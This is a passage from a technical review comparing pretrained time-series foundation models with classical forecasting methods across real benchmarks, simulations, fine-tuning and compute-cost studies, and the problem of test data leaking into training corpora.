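Predicting the winner in advance would save a planner from running both kinds of model. Tan Jerome and Simon trained a random forest to predict a dataset's group from four features: the length of the training data, the strength of its seasonality, its noise level and its average autocorrelation. They tested it on each dataset in turn after training it on the other 29. It was right 40.0% of the time and identified none of the six early classical wins. Always guessing "pretrained always ahead" would have been right 53.3% of the time.

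The datasets where the classical methods won early had the lowest noise levels in the study, possibly because simple extrapolation is hard to beat on smooth, persistent series. The researchers had expected noisy series to favour the classical methods early, reasoning that pretraining has little to add when most of the variation is random.

Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, had more success with a single feature. Cherif compared the small version of Chronos-Bolt with four classical methods on 36 series, forecasting each from eight origins. Trend strength compares the variance of the remainder $R$, after removing the trend $T$ and the season, with the variance of trend and remainder together:

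$$F_T = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(T + R)}\right)$$

If the remainder has a variance of 1 and the trend and remainder together have a variance of 4, the trend strength is 0.75. Chronos-Bolt won on 78% of the series with weak trends and on 44% of those with strong trends. On the weak-trend series its MASE was 0.982, compared with 1.671 for ETS.

Much of that gap comes from a few failures by ETS. On one half-hourly load series, ETS had a MASE of 5.67, compared with 1.01 for seasonal naive and 0.28 for Chronos-Bolt. On the weak-trend series, Chronos-Bolt's error was 13% lower than that of seasonal naive, which scored 1.134. Cherif also tried choosing a method by trend strength on datasets left out of the analysis, but this did no better than always using Chronos-Bolt.

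Soni and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy from choosing a model for each series. Their rule uses the pretrained model if a series passes any one of four tests on its past values, such as high seasonal autocorrelation, and otherwise uses a simple linear network trained on the M4 data. The rule chose the pretrained model for 32% of the daily M4 series and achieved a MASE of 1.179, against 1.206 for using the pretrained model on every series. The main benefit was therefore that the pretrained model, which needs more compute, ran on about two-thirds fewer series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) also reports only modest improvements from choosing models by structural feature, and concludes that a single feature is not enough.

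Tan Jerome and Simon propose one rule that requires no trial run. They recommend starting with a zero-shot model, without further training, when a series has fewer than 700 training points and at least slight seasonality. Ten of their datasets meet these conditions. With less than 20% of the history, the classical methods lost on four of the ten and had too few points to run on the other six. With the full history, they won on four. On monthly data from the M3 competition, ARIMA's MASE was 0.602 and the best pretrained model's was 2.061.

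The rule is weaker than it appears. Tan Jerome and Simon chose the threshold after seeing the results, and had no seasonal dataset of between 579 and 4,383 points to test it on. The pretrained models also had the full history in the comparisons the rule is based on. For series the rule doesn't cover, Tan Jerome and Simon recommend a pilot on 5–10% of the data, which would work better if the pretrained and classical models received the same history.

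### M4 series with shortened histories

Ebrahim and colleagues ran that fairer comparison on their 1,000 monthly M4 series. They gave every method only the last 24, 48 or 96 months of each series and tested it on the same 18 months as before. They kept the MASE scale from the full history, so a change in a method's score reflects only the change in its data.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
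|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.158 | 1.023 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| AutoETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

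With two years of data, TiRex's error is 6% lower than the combination's and 13% lower than AutoARIMA's. Ebrahim and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance. With four years, the combination is about as accurate as the best pretrained models, and with more history their errors stay within about 2% of each other. AutoARIMA needs four years of data to match TiRex's accuracy with two. Pretraining is therefore worth about two extra years of monthly data to someone who would otherwise use AutoARIMA, and somewhat less to someone who would use the combination.

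These results suggest that the 700-point rule covers too many series. Most of the full M4 histories are well under 700 months long, but the combination does about as well on them as the pretrained models. For monthly data, the advantage of pretraining mostly disappears after about 48 points.

The advantage on short histories also depends on the pretrained model. Chronos-Bolt had a higher error than AutoETS with 24 months of history, and a higher error than the combination at every length. It was the best pretrained model on 20 of the 30 datasets in the break-even study, so newer models might have moved some of the break-even points later.

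Seasonal naive uses only the last 12 months, so its error is the same in every column. On the M4 series, it loses to all the other methods even with two years of data, but on simulated series with a strong yearly pattern and the same amount of history, it easily beats AutoETS and AutoARIMA. The M4 series have strong trends, which seasonal naive cannot follow, so the automatic methods lose less there by leaving out the seasonal component.

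A new solar plant is the extreme case, because it has no output history. In *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026), Prophet and two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, had errors within about 2% of one another on one of two datasets when none of them had any history. Once the pretrained models received observed output, their errors fell by about half and were 1.7 to 2 times lower than Prophet's. Prophet's forecasts barely changed when output became available, so the pretrained models were being compared with a method that was not learning from the new data. A seasonal naive forecast, which needs only one day of output, would have been a more demanding baseline.

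### Training a pretrained model further

An organisation with a long history can also use it to train a pretrained model further, which researchers call fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it has a million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have only 16,000, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a small dataset.

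Tan Jerome and Simon found little benefit from either LoRA or full fine-tuning. With all the training data, LoRA improved on the best zero-shot model for 16 of the 30 datasets, but the median improvement was only 0.6%. The error fell by more than 5% on three datasets and rose by more than 5% on 11. The largest increases were on short series, including 52% on weekly M4 data. Full fine-tuning beat zero-shot use on nine datasets. With very little data, it sometimes failed completely. For example, the largest Moirai model had a MASE of 20 to 26 on hospital data, compared with 1.22 for the best zero-shot model.

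Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, are more positive. They fine-tuned Chronos-2 and the latest TinyTimeMixer on 95 GIFT-Eval tasks, using the same settings for every dataset. These are Chronos-2's quantile losses relative to seasonal naive, averaged by dataset size:

| Dataset size | Zero-shot | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.577 |
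| Medium | 0.364 | 0.357 | 0.387 |
| Large | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.322 |

LoRA improved the forecasts by 2% on medium datasets and 3% on large ones, but worsened them by 13% on small ones. Full fine-tuning gave worse forecasts than zero-shot use at every dataset size.

Laglil and colleagues nevertheless call fine-tuning "generally beneficial", because zero-shot Chronos-2 was the best option in only five of 15 combinations of field and horizon. That count compares zero-shot with the best of three fine-tuning methods, again chosen after the fact. The method they recommend for Chronos-2, LoRA on all the training data, beat zero-shot in eight combinations, did worse in six and tied in one. It did worse at all three horizons for energy and slightly better for sales (0.364 against 0.369). For the nature group, which includes air quality, it did worse at short and medium horizons and marginally better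 at the long one. Their numbers are therefore close to those of Tan Jerome and Simon, and the disagreement is mostly about how to summarise them.

In the household experiment by Karaouli and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced TimesFM's error by only 3%. The large gains in the office building are the main exception, probably because the zero-shot models there had only 24 hours of context. Fine-tuning adds less when a model already has several weeks of history as context.

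### What each side costs to run

Tan Jerome and Simon assume that a foundation model requires graphics cards and engineering work, so it must justify that investment. Timings by Ebrahim and colleagues weaken the computing part of this assumption. They timed each method on the same 200 monthly series of 96 values, and the last column scales their timings up to 10,000 series.

| Method | Hardware | Time per series | Time for 10,000 series |
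|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | One processor core | 2.8 ms | 28 seconds |
| Theta | One processor core | 9.1 ms | 1.5 minutes |
| AutoETS | One processor core | 107 ms | 18 minutes |
| AutoARIMA | One processor core | 2,370 ms | 6.6 hours |
| TimesFM-3 | Consumer graphics card | 25 ms | 4 minutes |
| TimesFM-3 | Processor, 12 threads | 47 ms | 8 minutes |

TimesFM-3 runs quickly even without a graphics card, although it uses about 1.3 gigabytes of memory. The combination that matches it on M4 takes about 2.5 seconds per series, about a hundred times as long as TimesFM-3 on the graphics card, and AutoARIMA accounts for nearly all of that time. A company with a 16-core server could run the combination on 10,000 monthly series in under half an hour, so computing time is unlikely to determine which to use for monthly or weekly planning.

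Timings depend heavily on the setup. Soni and colleagues measured 283 milliseconds per series for TimesFM-2.5, over ten times Ebrahim and colleagues' figure for the larger TimesFM-3, and suspect that they batched the series inefficiently. Their linear network took 0.13 milliseconds on a processor. Computing the features for their selection rule takes about seven times as long as running the linear network, so the rule saves money only if a forecast from the pretrained model costs more than about 11 times as much as one from the linear network.

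*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compared 24 methods on daily electricity use in 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. On one graphics card, Chronos-2 took 8.5 seconds, Chronos-Bolt took 11 seconds and TimesFM-2.5 took 200 seconds. AutoETS took 4.6 minutes and AutoARIMA 17 minutes. Chronos-2 was also the most accurate method one day ahead, so in this case the user did not have to trade accuracy for speed. Obermeier and colleagues likewise found that foundation models had no computational disadvantage compared with tree-based models on energy data, because the trees need training for each series.

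Hyndman lists drawbacks of pretrained models that are harder to measure than running time, including hosting, dependence on a vendor and the difficulty of explaining a forecast, and argues that they can outweigh a real gain in accuracy. When an AutoARIMA model forecasts badly, an analyst can examine its parameters, while TimesFM-3's weights have no individual meaning. Ebrahim and colleagues think this difference may matter more than accuracy in regulated settings, where a company has to justify its forecasts.

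## Simulated series whose generating process is known

With real data, the pretrained model may have trained on the test series, and when a classical method loses, it is hard to tell whether it was the wrong model or the right model badly fitted. Simulation addresses both problems. A researcher writes a formula with a random component, generates thousands of series from it, withholds the last values of each and scores the forecasts of those values. No model can have trained on series that did not exist before the experiment, and the formula determines which classical model is correct.

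A pretrained model may still have trained on the type of series used in a simulated test, because many such tests use the same shapes as synthetic training data. Synthetic data are now a core component of the leading pretrained models, according to *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). For the first TimesFM, Google Research generated autoregressive moving-average series, piecewise linear trends, and sine and cosine waves. The survey *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a similar approach for Datadog's Toto. *MACROCAST* (2026), a model for economic data, extends the generator library of the Chronos family and trains on series that include sawtooth waves and step functions.

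### Nine processes and 7,200 series

In the largest simulation, Ebrahim and colleagues generated 200 series from each of nine processes at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values) and forecast the next 12 values. The simplest process is a first-order autoregression with a mean of 100. Apart from noise, it moves 30% of the remaining distance back to the mean each month, so after a value of 110, the best forecasts for the next two months are 107 and 104.9.

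The last column of the table counts the lengths at which TimesFM-3 had a lower MASE than seasonal naive, Theta, AutoETS, AutoARIMA and the combination of the last three.

| Process | Classical family that fits it | Lengths won by TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order autoregression | ARIMA | 4 of 4 |
| Autoregression with a moving-average term | ARIMA | 3 |
| Wandering level with upward drift | ARIMA | 0 |
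| Yearly pattern that drifts over time | ARIMA | 0 |
| Level, trend and yearly pattern | Exponential smoothing | 0 |
| Sudden jump in level, 70% of the way through the history | None | 2 |
| S-shaped growth that flattens out | None | 1 |
| Intermittent demand | None | 4 |
| Autoregression with calm and volatile periods | ARIMA, except for the intervals | 2 |

TimesFM-3 won 16 of the 36 settings (a setting is one process at one length) and AutoARIMA won 10. Four of TimesFM-3's wins were on intermittent demand, where always forecasting zero did even better. In paired tests, TimesFM-3 was significantly better than each of the other classical methods in most settings. Against AutoARIMA, it was significantly better in 11 settings, significantly worse in nine, and not significantly different in 16.

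Before producing any forecasts, Ebrahim and colleagues wrote a protocol that fixed the processes, methods and tests and included five predictions. By their computer's timestamps, they finished it 22 minutes before the first forecast file, but the first public copy dates from the next day, so outsiders cannot verify the order. None of the five predictions held without qualification. For example, they expected a classical method of the correct family to beat TimesFM-3 by the most on the shortest series, but TimesFM-3 usually did better on those series.

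### How badly each method can fail

An average hides a method's complete failures, which matter to a company that forecasts thousands of series without inspecting them. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore divided each method's MASE in a setting by the lowest MASE in that setting, so a ratio of 2 means twice the lowest error. They compared 15 methods and configurations, and the table gives the main ones.

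| Method | Average ratio | Worst ratio | Settings within 10% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 78% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.12 | 2.18 | 67% |
| AutoARIMA | 1.13 | 2.22 | 64% |
| TiRex | 1.12 | 2.24 | 64% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.14 | 2.75 | 67% |
| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.24 | 3.00 | 44% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.30 | 3.06 | 58% |
| AutoETS | 1.31 | 3.50 | 31% |
| Theta | 1.48 | 4.69 | 19% |
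| Seasonal naive | 1.35 | 5.70 | 25% |

TimesFM-3 is the only method that never did badly. The other pretrained models were no safer than AutoARIMA, so the benefit can't be credited to pretraining in general. The comparison also depends on two settings, the seasonal processes with only 24 values. Without them, AutoARIMA's worst ratio against the classical methods and TimesFM-3 falls to 1.62, while TimesFM-3's stays at 1.31. Ebrahim and colleagues chose the worst ratio as a summary after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned paired tests.

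TimesFM-3 also handled the sudden jump in level well. The jump raised every classical method's volatility estimate, and their 80% intervals became so wide that they contained 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%. A shop whose sales doubled after a competitor closed would have a similar history, and it would hold far too much stock if it relied on the classical intervals.

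### The right model with too little data

These are the MASE values for the two seasonal processes:

| Process | Months of history | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting yearly pattern (ARIMA) | 24 | 1.03 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| | 48 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| | 96 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| | 200 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Level, trend and yearly pattern (exponential smoothing) | 24 | 1.14 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
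| | 48 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| | 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | 200 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

With 24 months of data from an exponential smoothing process, AutoETS had 2.7 times the error of seasonal naive, although the true model was among its candidates. Because of the penalty on extra parameters, AutoETS chose a level-only model, which forecasts a flat line, for all 200 series. The yearly pattern swings about 10 units above and below the level, so even a flat line at the right level would miss by about 6 units in an average month, while the noise has a standard deviation of 2.

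AutoARIMA also chose non-seasonal models but did less badly, probably because two or more autoregressive terms can reproduce a smooth yearly wave for a while. Seasonal naive did not have this problem because it estimates nothing.

A method from the correct family can still forecast poorly if the history is too short to estimate it. To measure how much error comes from having to choose the model, Ebrahim and colleagues ran an ARIMA method that was given the true orders and estimated only the coefficients. It beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 settings with ARIMA data. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 values, AutoARIMA's error was 10–14% higher than this method's because it had to search for the orders. Knowing the true orders did not help on the seasonal process with 24 months, where 156 of the 200 fits did not converge.

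AutoARIMA became more accurate than TimesFM-3 once the series had four or more yearly cycles. Its error was 21–24% lower on the drifting yearly pattern and 4–12% lower on the exponential smoothing data. On the drifting pattern, TimesFM-3 also had a higher error than seasonal naive at every length. The classical methods were given the seasonal period, an advantage TimesFM-3 did not have. But when the researchers gave TimesFM-3 the month as a covariate, its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal settings.

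AutoETS scored 2.41 on 96 months of the drifting pattern because of an error in StatsForecast, whose optimiser returned a seasonal pattern that hardly updates. The original R version scored 1.04 on the same series. It reproduced the failures with 24 months, so those come from the method rather than the software.

### Testing for seasonality changes the yardstick

An analyst does not always know whether a series is seasonal, and many automatic systems test for it. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment with parameters drawn at random for each series, once with the true period supplied and once with a statistical test in its place. The test needs at least three cycles, so it treats every series with 24 months as non-seasonal. These are the MASE values for the drifting yearly pattern at that length:

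| Method | Period supplied | Period tested |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.09 | 4.26 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| AutoARIMA's ratio to the best method | 2.1 | 1.6 |

AutoARIMA's forecasts were no better with the test, but its ratio improved because seasonal naive, without its period, simply repeated the last value. Across all settings, the lowest worst-case ratio of any classical method fell from 2.12 to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. Much of AutoARIMA's apparent unreliability therefore comes from comparing it with a rule that already has the right period. A planner with two years of monthly sales knows the period, so the higher ratio is the relevant one, and the planner can avoid the problem by using seasonal naive.

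The random parameters raised TimesFM-3's worst ratio from 1.31 to 1.56. Adding outliers to the history favoured TimesFM-3 over AutoARIMA on the seasonal processes, by 14% on the one with a drifting pattern and 10% on the other. Real sales contain many such outliers, from promotions and recording errors, so the clean simulations probably make AutoARIMA look somewhat better than it would on real data.

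### Forecasting 48 steps ahead

TimesFM-3's advantage does not last over long horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues regenerated the series with 48 future values and forecast those values with the classical methods and three pretrained models. The table gives the worst ratio to the best method in each part of the horizon, excluding the S-shaped process.

| Method | Steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 |
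|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 3.33 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 |

The pretrained models did worse on the S-shaped process. By the end of the 200-value history, the series had climbed from 20 and levelled off near 200, where it stayed. All three models forecast a decline. By step 48, the average forecast was 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. Over the 48 steps, their MASE was 5.30, 8.37 and 12.22, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value.

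The forecasts moved toward the historical mean, which is about 66 by the process's formula because most of the history precedes the growth. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish the cause. The same could happen to a product that sold little for years, took off and then held steady.

Cherif found a related tendency in a smaller experiment. He added noise and a seasonal pattern to known trends, forecast 24 steps, and divided the slope of each forecast by the true slope. A ratio of 1 means the method continued the trend correctly, and 0 means the forecast was flat.

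| True trend | ETS | Theta | Chronos-Bolt (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Rise that flattens out | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| Exponential growth | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Chronos-Bolt continued only about a third of the slope when growth was exponential. This flattening helped when there was no trend, because ETS extended slopes that were only noise and Chronos-Bolt did not. It would also explain why Chronos-Bolt did best on real series with weak trends. Theta, a classical method, also flattens straight-line and exponential trends, so a method can do this without pretraining.

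One likely source of the caution is the training loss. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compares the original Chronos, which predicts tokens, with Chronos-Bolt, which minimises the quantile loss. It finds that models with a quantile or squared-error loss pull forecasts toward the median or mean of the possible outcomes. If 60% of similar training series levelled off and 40% kept growing, the median forecast would level off, which is sensible on average but wrong whenever the growth continues. Several of the researchers also developed the Chronos models, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the flaw.

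### SimpleTimeBench

For SimpleTimeBench, Ghoroghchian, Stein and colleagues used 28 patterns with an obvious best forecast, from straight lines and sawtooth waves to pure noise. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto received 208 values and forecast the next 48. The table gives Chronos-2's results on five patterns. The middle column is its error divided by the error of always forecasting the historical mean. The last column is the share of steps at which the forecast and the historical mean were on the same side of the outcome, which should be about 0.5.

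| Pattern | Relative error | Share of forecasts on the mean's side |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Sawtooth wave | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Wave that dies away | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Exponential growth | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Wave that speeds up (a chirp) | 1.06 | 0.87 |

On the chirp, Chronos-2 did worse than a constant forecast. On exponential growth, its error was a quarter of the constant forecast's, but its forecast still grew too slowly. Large patches may contribute to the failure on the chirp, since Yu and colleagues found that Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 values missed fast oscillations that a version without patches captured. In *SynTSBench* (2025), neural networks without pretraining also did worst on accelerating trends, so the difficulty with exponential growth is not limited to pretrained models.

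Ghoroghchian and colleagues report that all three models hedge toward the mean, with average shares of 0.69 for Chronos-2, 0.66 for Toto and 0.80 for Moirai across trends and waves. This measure exaggerates the problem because it counts a tiny shortfall the same as a large one. Chronos-2's share for straight lines is 0.98, nearly the worst possible, but its error there is only 1% of the constant forecast's. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence of failure on accelerating patterns but weak evidence of failure on plain trends and regular cycles. The benchmark also has no AutoETS or AutoARIMA results, although classical methods should forecast many of the patterns easily.

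The leading-indicator test is stronger evidence against the models. They received a covariate that was an exact copy of the target shifted 48 steps ahead, so copying its last 48 values would have given a perfect forecast. On random walks, adding this covariate reduced Chronos-2's error relative to repeating the last value only from 1.02 to 0.98. Moirai's relative error rose from 1.07 to 5.06, and it rose almost as much when the covariate was an unrelated series, so the extra input mostly disrupted its forecasts.

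When Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 the target's future values as a covariate known in advance, the model reproduced them almost perfectly. A user who knows that one series leads another by 48 steps could therefore shift the leading series by 48 steps and enter it as a known future covariate.

Further training on leading indicators cut the error on random walks from 1.02 to 0.77, whereas copying the indicator would cut it to zero. Training on all 28 patterns together reduced the median relative error by less than 2%. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot learn so many basic patterns at once. But 15 of the patterns are random, and no amount of training can improve forecasts of them much without a leading covariate, so the choice of patterns partly explains the small gain.

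They also tested the idea on the Delaware River, where water passing one gauge reaches another, 100 miles downstream, about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream readings lowered the MASE of a linear network with 840 parameters from 8.82 to 6.69 and that of Chronos-2 from 7.16 to 6.74. Chronos-2 gained less from the covariate, but the two models' final errors were less than 1% apart. The same weakness could affect air-quality forecasts that use readings from an upwind station.

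### Do the results carry over to real series?

A simulation is useful to a retailer or grid operator only if real series resemble the simulated ones. Ebrahim and colleagues checked this against 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. They described each series by its regularity, the strength of its trend and seasonality, and the correlation between successive changes. They counted an M4 series as covered if a simulated series was about as close to it as other M4 series are. The nine processes with fixed parameters covered 48.5% of the M4 series, and the version with random parameters covered 75.8%.

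In a stricter check, the researchers predicted TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA on each M4 series from its advantage on the ten most similar simulated series. The correlation between predicted and actual advantage was 0.06, with an interval from about 0 to 0.125. Predicting the same advantage for every series would have worked as well. The ranking of methods on a simulated process therefore does not help predict which method will win on a particular real series, even one that looks similar.

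Solar, load and daily sales data resemble the simulations less than M4 does. Every simulated seasonal series has a single period of 12, and the longest history is 200 values, or about eight days of hourly load. None of the nine processes has covariates, night-time zeros or the sudden drops that clouds cause in solar output.

Comparing errors on simulated and real data directly can mislead. Karaouli and colleagues tested TiRex and TimesFM 2.0 on sums of sine waves and then on one household's electricity consumption. On the simplest waves, the models' mean absolute errors 128 steps ahead were 0.11 and 0.13, compared with 3.78 and 4.63 for the household. The researchers interpreted the difference as a failure to generalise to real data. However, the errors are in different units, and household consumption, unlike the waves, contains noise that no method can forecast.

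The failure of automatic classical methods on short seasonal histories is the result most likely to carry over, because its cause is visible in the fitted model. An analyst can check which form AutoETS or AutoARIMA chose for each series. If that form has no seasonal part but the product clearly sells more in December, the analyst can use seasonal naive or a pretrained model instead.

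## Training-data overlap and forecasts made before the outcome exists

Ebrahim and colleagues simulated their test series because few real ones are certain to be new to every pretrained model. Developers train these models on public collections of time series, and benchmark maintainers take their test data from the same collections. If a model has trained on a test series, or on one closely related to it, it may score better than it would on a company's own data.

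### How test data end up in training corpora

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), several of whom also ran the household-load study, traced the datasets behind 22 pretrained models. Of the 401 datasets that developers had used for training or testing, only 6%, about 24, had never been in any model's training data. A ranking of all 22 models on data that none of them was trained on would be limited to those 24 or so. A comparison of TiRex with AutoARIMA needs only data that TiRex was not trained on, and many more datasets qualify.

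Teams also use the same dataset differently. Lag-Llama's developers trained on Australian electricity demand, Moirai's trained on the earlier part and tested on the rest, and the Chronos and TimesFM developers kept it out of training and used it as a test. Datasets change name and form as researchers copy them. One set of electricity records is called both "Electricity" and "ECL", and "Elecdemand" contains part of the Australian data with its values divided by 1,000.

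Overlap is hard to check in the solar data. Chronos's training corpus includes solar output from every US state, while GIFT-Eval tests only on the Alabama plants, using data from another repository. Hourly is the only frequency the two have in common. TiRex's developers left the solar data out of training because they could not verify whether the two versions matched. Chronos-Bolt had the lowest error of the four pretrained models on GIFT-Eval's weekly solar task, and training on data from these plants may be part of the reason. It did not have the lowest error on the hourly data.

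### What the model may have seen

Overlap is most serious when a model has trained on the test values themselves. It may have partly memorized them, so its score is poor evidence of how well it would forecast a new series.

A model may instead have trained only on the earlier part of a series, as the original Chronos did with the monthly M4 data. The forecast is still a fair test, because the model has no information about the outcome and a classical method fits the same earlier values. But it is not a zero-shot test, because the model's weights already reflect that particular series, which would not be true of a shop's private sales records.

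Training data can also leak information by including related series from the test period. Joaquín Amat Rodrigo and Javier Escobar Ortiz showed this in 2024 with public transport in Madrid. They trained two versions of a model on bus, road and train traffic, without any metro data, and tested both on the metro. One version's training data stopped before the test period, while the other's continued through it. The second version's error was 43% lower (248 against 439), because the same holidays and disruptions affect every form of transport.

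Almost all the training data in that experiment were closely related to the test series. Meyer and colleagues tested a case with a smaller share of related series. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices that were not in the test, and forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. In one version the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Up to May 2020, the version with the later data had a 12% lower error on average over ten runs and did better in eight of them. One run accounted for a third of the gain, so the size of the effect is uncertain. After May, the two versions were equally accurate.

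The equivalent for this report's subjects would be training on a region's weather and testing on its solar output, or training on a city's traffic and testing on its air quality. TimesFM-3's corpus runs to 2023, so it overlaps in time with older test data such as M4 and the KDD Cup air-quality series. Nobody has measured how much this overlap helps a model of that size.

Meyer and colleagues also count different frequencies of the same source as related, so they would not accept a test on daily sales for a model trained on the weekly totals. The TiRex and fev-bench teams treat different frequencies as separate.

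A classical method fitted to one series avoids all of these problems. When AutoETS forecasts a bakery's sales for next week, it estimates every parameter from that bakery's sales up to today, so it cannot access later values if the tester withholds them. Researchers chose its default settings partly from results on old competition data, but these settings are too few to store a series.

### How much overlap changes the scores

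A 2024 benchmark accidentally included three datasets that some of the tested models were trained on. Meyer and colleagues report that these models had a mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than the best models without the overlap. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that the other models' errors were 47–184% higher, which would make the errors of the models with overlap 32–65% lower. On the datasets without known overlap, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3–14%.

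A more widely quoted figure is that a 0.1% overlap can shift the percentage error by 8 to 29 points. It comes from an experiment by Salesforce's GIFT-Eval team, which Meyer and colleagues summarise. The team compared an earlier release of Moirai models, whose training corpus contained 0.1% of the GIFT-Eval test data, with Moirai models it had trained on a new corpus containing none of that data. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, averaged over three model sizes.

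| Horizon | Clean corpus | Corpus with overlap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Medium | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
| Long | 125% | 96% | 29 points |

The gap grew with model size, from 4 points for the smallest model to 34 for the largest, as expected if larger networks memorise more.

The 0.1% is the overlap with the whole test collection, but the gaps are averages over only the overlapping datasets, all of them road traffic. They therefore do not show that a 0.1% overlap would move a model's pooled benchmark score by 29 points. The two corpora also differed in more than the overlap, so the experiment does not isolate leakage. A third of the long-horizon gap comes from one case, in which the largest clean model had an error of 169% while the medium-sized one had 61%. The larger error looks more like a problem with that particular model than an effect of not having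 seen the test data.

The published scores also probably contain a copying error. The medium- and long-horizon scores for hourly Seattle traffic are identical to the short- and medium-horizon scores for another dataset. Removing either set puts the medium-horizon gap between 11 and 17 points and hardly changes the short- and long-horizon gaps.

### Rules for disclosure

fev-bench relies on developers to report which of its tasks overlap with their training data, and the maintainers replace only the scores on those tasks, as they did for Moirai 2.0. A developer who reports nothing keeps every score, so the rule works only if developers are thorough and honest. Outsiders often cannot check. Nicolaysen points out that Mistral discloses neither the training data of its Timestral models nor the date at which those data end.

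Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that "zero-shot" describes only what happens to a model's weights, and that developers should also state what information the model could use. Their proposed audit checklist covers the origin of the training data, how the model receives the series, the type of forecast and its score, any covariates or retrieved series, and the computing budget. They would also split leaderboards into separate tracks for models that see only past values, models that look up similar series in a database, and models that use covariates.

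The proposal would make comparisons clearer, but Kong and colleagues have not tested it. The checklist also omits the date of the latest training observation, which a tester would need to rule out leakage from related series. Meyer and colleagues instead want benchmarks that let developers train on anything but use only test values later than the newest training data of any model in the comparison.

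### TS-Arena

Meyer's group built TS-Arena, a platform where participants must submit each forecast before the outcome exists (*TS-Arena*, 2026). It covers 186 energy series from Germany's SMARD data service, the Finnish grid operator Fingrid and several American grid operators. It groups them into 14 challenges for load, generation and prices, and starts a new round of each every day.

In the challenge for quarter-hourly German load, for example, the platform opens a round at 08:00 UTC and provides the latest 1,000 values, about ten days of data. Participants have until 08:14 to submit forecasts for the next 96 quarter-hours, and the platform rejects late submissions. The first outcome arrives after the deadline, and the platform computes each model's MASE once the full day has passed. In the hourly challenges, participants forecast three days ahead.

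The platform ranks models with the Elo rating system used in chess. In each round it compares every pair of participating models, and the one with the lower average MASE wins. Beating a highly rated model raises a rating more than beating a low-rated one. Models are compared only in rounds they both entered, so a new model can join at any time.

These are the standings at the end of 2025, after more than 5,000 rounds:

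| Method | Rounds | Elo rating | Mean MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 0.682 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1,150 | 1263 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1,902 | 1240 | 0.747 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 5,090 | 1214 | 0.723 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 5,088 | 1178 | 0.737 |
| Moirai 1.1 (medium size) | 5,090 | 1113 | 0.753 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |
| Seasonal average | 5,101 | 866 | 1.086 |
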